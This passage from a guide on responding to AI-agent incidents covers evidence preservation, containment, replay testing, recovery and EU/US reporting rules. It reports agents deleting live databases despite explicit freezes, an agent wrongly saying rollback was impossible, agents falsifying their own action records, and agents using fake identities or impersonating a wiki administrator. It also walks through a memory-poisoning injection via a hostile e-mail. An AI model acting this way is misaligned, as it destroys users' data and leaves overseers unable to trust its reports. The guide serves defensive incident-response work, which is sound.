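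### What to save first

| Evidence | What to copy | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator's instructions, the user's request and the approval rules, with version numbers | An engineer edits them during the repair |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, scaffolding version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is | The supplier updates or retires the model |
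| Conversation and tool records | The text the model received at each step, its raw output and the tool results | The session expires or the log overwrites old entries |
| Memory | The whole store of notes, with the date of each | Another task or another agent changes it |
| Retrieved documents | The copies the agent read, including any hidden text | The owner or the attacker edits the page |
| Tokens | Each token's identifier, permissions, expiry time and history of use, but not the secret itself | A service may stop listing a token after someone revokes it |
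| Affected systems | Databases, files, accounts, scheduled jobs and message queues as the agent left them | Staff start putting things right |

The raw output is important because investigators can't recreate a missing transcript by asking the question again. As CoSAI points out, a model generally won't produce the same text twice, even from the same input.

An organisation that hosts its own model should also copy the model's weights and the index the agent uses to look up documents. A customer of a hosted model has no access to the weights, so it should note the exact model version and, within the first hour, ask the supplier to keep its logs. Responders should record a cryptographic hash of every copy and the name of everyone who handles it, so they can later show that nobody altered the evidence.

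### Stopping quickly without losing evidence

The team should contain an agent that is still doing harm before making forensic copies, although CoSAI recommends copying first. If the invoice agent is leaking four invoices a minute and copying its disk takes 20 minutes, another 80 invoices will leak before the copy is finished. But switching the machine off immediately would erase its working memory. The team can usually avoid both losses by using controls outside the machine to cut the agent off, while leaving the machine on.

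1. Block the agent's sending tools, revoke its tokens and close its network connections, except the one to the log store. If this takes two minutes, eight more invoices leave.
2. Turn off automatic restarts, log deletion and clean-up. Software that deletes each task's temporary environment is a good safeguard on normal days, but here it would delete the evidence.
3. Copy what a shutdown would erase, such as working memory, running programs and queued actions. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, responders can often suspend it, which freezes every program and saves the memory to disk.
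4. Copy the disk, the agent's notes and the affected systems, and export the logs of every service the agent used.
5. Shut the machine down and begin repairs.

The first step does not help when an agent is deleting files on its own machine. In the Claude Code case, the agent deleted 466 files a second, so a ten-second delay would mean losing another 4,660 files. In this situation, responders should suspend the machine or cut its power, even though they may lose the contents of its working memory.

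### Reconstructing the sequence of events

Investigators usually work backwards from the damage. They start with what the mail server, database or bank recorded, because the agent could not easily have changed those records. They then find the token and task behind each action and look at what the agent had read beforehand.

The timeline below is for the invented incident in which the invoice agent forwards invoices to a stranger.

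| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Mail server | An e-mail arrives from an address that resembles a supplier's |
| 09:40 | Agent's record | The agent reads the e-mail during a harmless task and saves a note about where to send copies of invoices |
| 11:05 | Agent's record | A different clerk asks a question, and the scaffolding loads the note |
| 11:06 | Mail server | The first invoice goes to the stranger |

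The agent did not read the hostile e-mail during the task that leaked the invoices. An investigator who examined only that task would find an odd note and might conclude that the model had invented it. Only the 09:40 entry, which shows the agent saving the note, connects the leak to the e-mail.

Language models can speed up the reading. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) reports from his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic that Claude was excellent at searching logs but poor at separating causes from things that merely happened at the same time. A person should therefore check any cause the model proposes. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic work. The hidden instruction that the invoice agent followed is still in the transcript, so any model that reads the transcript should run in isolation, without tools that can send or change anything.

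### Telling the causes apart

Four kinds of cause call for different repairs.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Test | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An outsider's text asks for what the agent did, or someone used its token when it had no task | Replay the step with and without the text | Remove the text and replace the tokens |
| Configuration fault | A permission or tool allowed something nobody meant to allow | Run the same command from an ordinary script | Correct the setting |
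| Model error | The agent was doing the right task but had a fact wrong | Replay the step with the fact corrected | Supply better information and add a check |
| Uninstructed action | The agent got round a limit or went far beyond its task, and no text told it to | Block its usual route in a test and see whether it looks for another | Tighten the limits and have specialists examine the model |

An incident often has several causes. For example, a hostile e-mail may trigger a leak that is possible because the agent's token gives it more access than it needs. Even when the team finds a configuration fault, the agent may have exploited it without being instructed to. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect highly capable agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The team should record and repair both what started the incident and what allowed it to do harm.

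The hardest diagnosis to confirm is that the agent acted without any instruction. If the agent read a web page that has since changed and nobody saved a copy, investigators can't rule out that the page contained a hostile instruction, so they can only call the diagnosis probable.

### Replaying the fault

One replay, like one clean test, shows very little because the fault may not appear every time. If it appeared in 8 per cent of runs, the rate in the AISI tests, investigators would need 36 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The replay conditions may also differ from the original ones if the supplier has since updated the model or the agent has saved new notes.

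Repeating only the step where the agent went wrong is often better than replaying the whole run. Investigators give the same model the saved text from just before that step 100 times, then another 100 times with the suspicious passage removed. If the model tries to forward an invoice 34 times with the passage and never without it, the passage was very probably a cause. These tests must run with fake mail and ledger services and without working access tokens, or the investigation could leak more invoices.

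### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When someone asks an agent why it deleted a file, the model produces text that fits the conversation, as it does for any other question. It can read the transcript if the scaffolding supplies it, but it usually has no record of the computation behind its earlier choice. An accusing question also makes an apology likely. Reasoning that the model wrote before the action is somewhat better evidence, because nobody had yet suggested an explanation. Investigators still need to compare that reasoning with the tool calls, especially since some agents in the OpenAI case falsified parts of their own records.

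An agent's account can still be a useful lead. If it mentions a configuration file, investigators can check the file. They should not rely on the account for anything they have not checked, including whether the data can be recovered.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted his live database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

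Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and described itself as panicking over empty query results. It also told him that a rollback would not work. It was right about the commands but wrong about the rollback, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack (2025) quoted Replit's documentation, which described rollback as covering database changes.

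SaaStr described the agent's false statement as deception and said it nearly prevented the recovery. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. A model without those documents can give a confident wrong answer without trying to deceive, so the false statement is not good evidence that the agent meant to mislead. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the statement.

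Neither SaaStr nor Replit blamed an attacker. The agent had broken an explicit limit, which would probably make this a control incident under the US agencies' later definition. Development work and live data also shared one database, a serious configuration fault that repeating the instruction to freeze did not fix.

Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically and confine the agent to the development one by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

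Replit's current documentation says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while published apps use a separate production one. But restoring a production backup replaces the current data, and a customer who picks the wrong backup needs help from Replit support to get that data back. Responders should therefore save a copy of the damaged database before restoring anything.

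### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

The nine-second deletion by Cursor is better documented because both the customer and its cloud provider published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, though some outlets give 25 April.

The agent sent one command to the cloud provider, Railway, that deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Early summaries, such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), described significant data loss.

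By 27 April, however, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway had initially indicated that recovery was impossible.

Crane published what he called the agent's written confession, but Railway's account explains more about the cause. Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it with an old programming interface. Users had 48 hours to cancel a database deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions through this interface took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

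In both cases the owner was told that the data was gone when it wasn't. Before accepting a loss, a team should stop all writing to the affected storage and quickly ask the provider's emergency contact whether it holds deleted copies, because the provider may keep them only for a short time. But a team can't count on recovering the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion of the television season destroyed months of work and left the show unable to air. Every important system needs at least one backup that the agent cannot delete with its tokens.

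### Undoing an agent's work

Restoring a full backup undoes every change made since the backup, including changes that had nothing to do with the agent. Suppose the last good backup of a supplier database is from 02:00, an agent starts making wrong changes at 10:00, and the team stops it at 15:00. A full restore would discard 13 hours of work to remove five hours of errors. If the agent made 120 of the day's 6,000 changes, it is usually better to restore the backup to a separate copy and use it to correct only the records the agent changed.

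Even that can overwrite good work, because restoring a record's 02:00 value would erase any correction a clerk has already made. Software can automatically restore records that still hold the value the agent wrote and send the rest to a person.

To undo an agent's action in an outside system, the team needs to take an opposite action, such as refunding a payment. Engineers call this compensation. The team should normally work in reverse order. If an agent added a supplier, placed an order and paid for it, staff should recover the payment and cancel the order before removing the supplier. They also need to update the records in the agent's own software to show what has happened. If engineers restore an agent to a state saved before the payment, its records will show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again.

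To clean poisoned memory, the team first finds the earliest hostile note and anything the agent later wrote because of it. It can then delete those notes or restore the whole memory store from a backup made before the poisoning, since a later backup would bring the hostile note back. CoSAI also recommends rebuilding the search index after removing poisoned documents, since the index may still hold copies of their contents. The team must also remove the original e-mail or web page, or the agent will read it again.

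Some effects are permanent. If a stranger has seen an invoice, staff can change the bank details and passwords it exposed, but they can't undo the disclosure. Goli describes an agent in AISI's tests that created fake identities to persuade an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. Deleting the fake accounts would not correct the maintainer's false beliefs, so someone would have to tell them about the deception.

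### How well recovery works in practice

Recovery features often disappoint the people who use them. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected public evidence on 50 systems for running agents. For the 38 in practical use, it found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in a real run.

| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved state | 27 | 1 |
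| Rolling back the agent's own changes | 15 | 1 |
| Using logs to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |
| All eight kinds of feature | 128 | 19 |

Another 54 reports described partial recovery, 45 described failure and 10 were unclear. One user ran an undo command to reverse an agent's bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In another case, the software reversed the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. None of the 38 systems offered compensating actions, such as refunds and cancellations, for what an agent had done in outside services, although researchers have tested such actions on benchmarks. Organisations therefore have to arrange these themselves.

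These numbers are not failure rates, because 98 of the 128 reports rest only on public bug reports, which people file when something breaks. AI agents also did most of the classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label himself. Comparing the features with each other is more informative, since the same bias affects all of them. Logs were the only feature with no outright failures, which is a good reason to save them before attempting a rollback.

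Few organisations seem to have tested their own recovery. In October 2026, the analyst firm theCUBE Research published a study based on interviews with 25 technology and security leaders, carried out with a partner, Qualitate, for theCUBE's own conference on cyber security and resilience. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports that 19 of the 25 had agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across systems.

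The four include organisations that had run only part of an exercise, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026). A firm running a conference on resilience has some interest in finding that companies are unprepared. The sample is also so small that, even if theCUBE had chosen the 25 at random, the true share that had tested an incident could be anywhere from about 5 to 36 per cent. The study is better evidence that well-staffed companies can have such gaps than of how common the gaps are.

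The interviewers asked whether an organisation could establish what an agent did, work out which systems and business processes it affected, and recover those processes. A team can take an afternoon to try answering these questions about a harmless task that one of its agents did the previous week.

### Conditions for restarting

The Cloud Security Alliance advises teams to decide before an incident what evidence they will require before restoring an agent's autonomy. Agreeing on this is much easier when nobody is waiting for the agent to return to service.

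| Condition | Evidence | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the cause, or has blocked every plausible one | Timeline and replay results | Incident response team |
| Nothing from the incident is still active | List of jobs, accounts and tokens removed or replaced | SOC |
| Memory and data are clean | Comparison with a copy from before the incident | Engineers and agent owner |
| The repair works | Repeated attack and clean test runs | Someone who did not make the repair |
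| Monitoring and the stop switch work | A planted copy of the event raises an alert, and the agent stops | SOC |
| People can take over again | Clerks have the access and time to do the work by hand | Agent owner |

If the cause was an action the agent was not instructed to take, the agent owner and the incident commander also need to get a written opinion from someone who understands the model before signing.

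If the team never finds the cause, it can still restart the agent with only the permissions that would be harmless under every remaining explanation. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to search the ledger but not to send mail.

### How many clean test runs are enough

If a fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of 300 runs in a row without it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. After 300 clean runs, a team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 1 per cent. To rule out a different rate with the same confidence, the team can divide three by that rate to get the approximate number of clean runs it needs.

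| Fault rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the fault appears during the test, the engineers have to repair it and start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different version. Restarting the count without an effective repair would be misleading. If the fault still occurred in 1 per cent of runs, a team that ran ten series of 300 runs would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one series without it.

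The calculation holds only if the runs resemble real use. Three hundred easy questions about paid invoices would not test for a fault that appears at month-end. The team should draw one series of runs at random from the agent's real tasks and base a second on the material from the incident, including the hostile e-mail. It should also run the old version on the second series for comparison. If the old version fails in 34 of 100 runs and the repaired one in none, the repair has clearly helped. If the old version fails only once in 100 runs, an unrepaired agent would still have about a 37 per cent chance of passing the next 100.

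A failure rate below 1 per cent may still be too high, because an agent that handles 200 tasks a day could fail almost twice a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it would fail less than once a year, the team would need about 219,000 test runs without a failure. For serious harm, testing cannot replace a technical limit that holds even when the model fails, such as an email token that only allows messages to known suppliers.

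Restarting the agent in stages provides further evidence from real use. For its first 300 tasks, the invoice agent might only search, with a person reading every record. For the next 300, it could draft replies for clerks to send, and after that send routine replies itself under closer monitoring than before. If the fault returns at any stage, the SOC stops the agent, and both signatories must approve the next restart.

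## Telling affected parties, authorities and the public

Repairs and test runs can take weeks, but people outside the organisation may need to act within hours. If an agent has sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the supplier can't warn its bank until someone tells the supplier about the leak. The organisation may also have to report to several authorities, sometimes before it knows the cause.

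### Who tells whom

An organisation that uses an agent and the company that developed its model have to inform different people. The organisation knows whose data the agent handled, so it tells its customers, its suppliers, the data protection authority and any regulator of its industry. It also tells the developer, which may be able to see whether other customers' agents have done the same thing. The developer reports to the authorities that oversee AI models and should warn other customers running the same version. A developer that runs agents itself, as OpenAI did in its tests, has both sets of duties.

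Many organisations buy a finished agent from a supplier that rents the model from another company. If the supplier handles personal data on a customer's behalf, European data protection law requires it to report a breach to the customer "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in hours. The customer's own reporting deadline normally starts only when the supplier tells it about the breach. A contract can set a limit of, say, 24 hours and require the supplier to state whether anyone misused data or access tokens. Salesloft's first notice in August 2025, for example, did not mention that anything had been stolen.

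Legal staff normally have the final say on notices, but urgent requests need an exception. If a confidential file is on a public website, the commander should be able to ask the site to remove it without waiting for a lawyer.

### Practices 8 to 10 of the US document

The last three practices in the October 2026 guidance are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. That order suits most incidents, because affected people who are told early can still limit their losses, and publication can wait until the information would no longer help an attacker.

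These practices depend partly on the reporting channel for outsiders that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up beforehand. For the invoice agent, this could be an address and phone number in the footer of every message it sends. The SOC should treat a message to that address as an alert, because it could wait for days in a general customer service queue.

The document's definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection. But the team may take several days to find out whether there was an attack, and suppliers whose invoices have leaked need the same warning either way. The team should therefore follow practices 8 to 10 whatever the cause.

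For practice 9, an American organisation can use CISA's incident reporting form. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA has added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use to get into systems and move around them. A report about an agent should also include its instructions, its model version and whether it had read outside content.

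### Binding rules in Europe and the United States

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by consultants at Deloitte Italy, advises organisations preparing for AI incidents to work out in the first 30 days which reporting rules apply to each AI system. It names the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), NIS2 (the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors) and DORA (the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms). The table adds the main American rules and is current as of early December 2026.

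| Rule | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | The organisation using it tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that carries "systemic risk" | The model's developer tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. |
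| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | The system's provider tells the national authority | Once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) | No practical effect until the high-risk rules start, on the same dates as Article 26 |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority, and also the people concerned if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after awareness for the authority, without undue delay for the people | In force |
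| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident in a listed sector, such as energy or health | The organisation tells the national response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | In force through national laws, which some countries passed late |
| DORA, Article 19 | Major computer incident at a financial firm | The firm tells its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness. Fuller report 72 hours after the first. | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
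| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" with a frontier model | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If death or serious injury is imminent, 24 hours, to a suitable public authority. | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | A large developer tells an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
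| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | The operator tells CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | Not yet in force |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 has nothing to apply to for now because of the July 2026 postponement, although Meghnagi and colleagues, writing in August 2026, described it as part of a framework entering its operational phase.

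Article 55 already applies, but only to developers of the most capable models. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to make their first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches to authorities may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring these reports only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. Legal staff should check the status of that proposal before writing the 72-hour figure into a response plan.

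The American infrastructure rule, based on a law Congress passed in 2022, is years late. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that the final version was two months away, but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino. The rule will add to existing reporting duties. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Electricity, gas, oil and water companies can reduce the work by preparing one factual record that staff adapt for each form.

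### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose an Irish bank uses an agent to file customers' complaints. One Sunday night the agent finds the archive full and, without instruction, uploads 2,300 complaints to a public file-sharing site. This is a control incident in the American sense, for which NSA (2026) gives the example of moving sensitive data to unauthorised external systems. The bank's legal deadlines depend on when its staff learn each fact.

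| Time | Event | Deadline that starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 23:00 | The agent uploads the file | None, because nobody at the bank knows |
| Monday 09:00 | An analyst opens the alert and stops the agent | DORA's outer limit for a first report, Tuesday 09:00 |
| Monday 09:20 | The commander asks the site to remove the file and keep its download log | None |
| Monday 11:00 | The team confirms that the file contains names, addresses and account numbers | GDPR report, Thursday 11:00 |
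| Monday 14:00 | The compliance officer classes the incident as major under DORA | First DORA report, Monday 18:00 |
| Monday 17:30 | The bank sends that report | Fuller DORA report, Thursday 17:30 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The bank tells the model's developer that customer data got out | The developer's own deadline, if Article 55 applies |

The DORA entry assumes that the incident meets the law's thresholds for a major incident, which are based on factors such as the services and clients affected, the data lost and the cost. Classifying the incident as major at 14:00 moved the first deadline from Tuesday morning to Monday evening. Staff shouldn't delay classifying an incident to gain time, because the supervisor will see when they had the facts.

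The GDPR deadline is less certain. European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably sure that a breach has affected personal data. That supports counting from 11:00, but an authority might argue that the bank should have known at 09:00. Aiming to notify by Thursday at 09:00 avoids that dispute and gives up only two hours. The 72 hours include weekends, so if a breach is confirmed on a Friday at 17:00, the notification is due on Monday at 17:00.

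Exposing account numbers and private complaints to a stranger probably creates a high risk, so the bank must also work out which customers are affected and tell them. Meghnagi and colleagues want responders to ask what a compromised session could reach, as well as what the attacker did. If the agent's token gave access to 40,000 complaints and complete logs show that the agent uploaded 2,300, the bank can write to those 2,300 customers. If part of the log is missing, the bank may have to assume that up to 40,000 customers are affected. The authority accepts approximate numbers, so the first report can give both figures.

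Whether the developer must report the leak is debatable. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so the leak could count as a serious incident under Article 55. If it does, a developer that has signed the code of practice would have 15 days from Tuesday to report it, or five if it judged the leak to be a serious cybersecurity breach.

The other rules do not apply. NIS2 covers banks, but banks report such incidents under DORA instead. If a water company had the same leak and it were significant, the company would have to send a NIS2 warning by Tuesday at 09:00. Articles 26 and 73 have not started to apply in practice, and filing complaints is probably not a high-risk use. The incident also falls far short of the harm covered by the California and New York laws.

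### Incidents that no rule covers

If the bank's network gateway had blocked the upload, the event would have been a near-miss. No personal data would have left the bank, so there would be no breach to report under the GDPR, and nothing would qualify as a major incident under DORA. NIS2 defines near-misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily, but no binding rule in the table would require the bank to tell anyone. The bank should still tell the agent's supplier, because another customer's gateway might not block the next attempt.

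California comes closest to a duty to report near-misses. Under its law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that deceived the bank rather than the model's developer would not count.

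Even the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face might not clearly qualify for mandatory reporting. There are no reports of injuries, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Some agents falsified records of their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue either way on whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that reports only what the law clearly requires could keep a similar case private.

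### The first notice

A useful first notice gives the confirmed facts, what the reader should do and when the next update will come, but it does not need to explain the cause. Under the GDPR, an organisation can send information in stages. The first report covers the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact. If it is late, it must also explain why.

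Each recipient needs something different. The file-sharing site needs the file's address and a request to keep the download log. The supervisor needs to know which services are affected. The developer needs the exact model version and the times of the relevant calls so it can save its logs. On Tuesday the bank might send its customers this message.

> On Sunday night, an AI agent that we use to file complaints copied 2,300 of them to a public website. Yours was one of them. It contained your name, address, account number and what you wrote to us. The website removed the file at 09:50 on Monday. Its log shows 14 downloads, and we don't know who made them. We have switched the agent off. We don't yet know why it did this, and we haven't ruled out an attack. Please be suspicious of anyone who contacts you about your complaint, and call the number on the back of your card if someone does. We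 will write again by Friday, even if we have nothing new to report.

The message mentions the 14 downloads, although they are embarrassing, because customers need to know about them to judge their risk. *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026) reports that CISA and the FBI have published advice on communicating under the pressure of an outage. Spin is particularly risky early in an agent incident, since the logs may soon contradict it.

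Phrases like "no evidence of misuse" also need care. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, includes the question of whether a team could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say it had found no evidence of tampering. If the bank has no download log, it should say that it cannot tell whether anyone copied the file.

Early accounts often understate the damage, as Hugging Face's first disclosure did, so a first notice can describe its figures as those confirmed so far. It should not attribute the incident to a hacker, a software bug or a model acting on its own until investigators have ruled out the other explanations. If the team later finds a hidden instruction in one of the complaints, the next update can give the cause without contradicting the first notice.

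### Do the US practices neglect victims?

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, published on 3 December, Parnes (2026) argues that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells security and incident response services for cloud systems, so he has a commercial interest in victims being better prepared.

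The document takes some account of victims through practice 8 and the reporting channel, and it counts the effect on external systems towards an incident's severity. It also builds on the general NIST guide to incident response, which any victim can use.

Still, the ten practices are steps for the organisation that runs the agent, and because they are voluntary, a victim cannot force anyone to follow them. The criticism is fair if the document is meant to serve everyone involved in an incident, but less fair if it is meant as advice to AI developers, its main audience.

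The binding rules have a larger gap, since the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to notify a company when the developer's agents break into its systems. Reports under these laws go to authorities or, under Article 26 of the AI Act, to companies in the supply chain. The GDPR protects people whose personal data is exposed, but it does not help a firm that has lost only source code. The victim may have more legal duties than the agent's operator. If another company's agent steals a bank's customer data, the bank still has to report to its supervisor and the data protection authority, using whatever it can learn about an agent it does not control.

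Victims can wait months to learn of an incident, as Services Australia did after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on its portal. A developer's confidential report to a regulator would not necessarily have informed the agency any sooner. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim there can alert the state directly.

Until the rules improve, organisations have to prepare for this role themselves. The SANS checklist asks whether a response plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including who to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its own customers. A victim could reasonably ask the agent's operator for:

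- every tool call that reached the victim's systems, with times and network addresses
- the files and credentials the agent read or copied, and where it sent them
- any accounts, scheduled jobs or messages it left behind
- confirmation that the operator has stopped related agents and kept the records

The operator may refuse to hand over full transcripts because they contain trade secrets or other victims' data. The operator can usually extract the parts that concern one victim, and a supply contract can require it to do so within a day. A victim with no contract has less leverage and may need a regulator or the police to ask on its behalf.

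### When to tell the public

A public account of an incident can reach victims the organisation has not identified, and it lets others check their own agents for the same fault. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion within three days of shutting out OpenAI's agents.

Another OpenAI case became public much later. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, describes agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began making edits in the name of one of its administrators, using an account whose name looked identical but contained a Cyrillic letter. Moody wrote on 9 September that the incident had become public only a few days earlier, although OpenAI apparently knew about it many months before. Earlier disclosure might have led other website owners to look for similar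 accounts during a summer when several developers' agents were getting out of their tests.

The organisation should delay publishing some details. If the agent exploited a flaw that the supplier has not yet fixed, a full description would help attackers. Police may also ask for a delay. The organisation can still publish the fact of the incident, the dates and the signs that others should look for. It should tell known victims before it publishes anything, so that they don't learn about the incident from the news.

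Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other issues. A public notice is clearer if it describes the agent's actions and the limits its operator had set. For example, other banks would know what to check after reading that "the agent uploaded 2,300 complaints because nothing blocked that website."

### Outside investigators and the OpenAI dismissals

Victims and regulators have little reason to trust a company's account of its own mistakes, so an outside investigation can help. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend partnering with independent external auditors and evaluators as part of preparation, which avoids having to negotiate access during an incident.

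Johnson reports that critics argue OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. A serious incident may call for both kinds of investigator. METR and Redwood could study why hundreds of agents joined an attack, while an incident response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network. Such a firm could also have assessed how OpenAI handled the incident, which METR and Redwood's review left out.

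Outside investigators need employees to speak to them openly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe that is. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

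The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the permission does not cover. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose findings embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases before judging.

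Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who reports a danger to a private evaluator such as METR. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. It does not list private evaluators, so an employee who gives METR the same information may have to rely on other laws or on the company's permission.

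An organisation can avoid much of this uncertainty by making a written agreement before the investigation starts. The agreement should name the employees who may speak to the investigators and the systems and records they may share. It should let those employees speak without a manager present, and name someone outside the affected team who can settle a dispute about confidential material within a day. If the organisation can remove passages from the final report, the investigators should be free to say so, as METR and Redwood were.

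### Incidents too large for one company

All these arrangements assume that the organisation can still stop its agent. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, consider what should happen if it can't. They wrote the report for RAND, an American non-profit research institute. They use "loss of control" to mean that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

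Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising such an event or clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They considered ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. For example, a developer could not directly switch off an agent running on rented servers in three countries. It would need the hosting companies to act, and might not know whom to call.

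For detection, the report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Governments should also improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources. Developers should write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting and provide disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers. The report also calls for better coordination across countries and industries.

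Governments have acted on some of this since July 2025. California now requires reporting and protects some whistleblowers, and New York's reporting duty is due to start in January. But the threshold is still missing, and a 15-day reporting limit is of little use when an agent is still spreading.

A company could decide now, without waiting for an official threshold, to call its national cyber security agency immediately if an agent keeps running after two different stop methods have failed, or if copies of it are running on machines the company does not control. The escalation path should include the agency's emergency number and the emergency contacts of the company's main hosting providers.

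## Writing a playbook and rehearsing it

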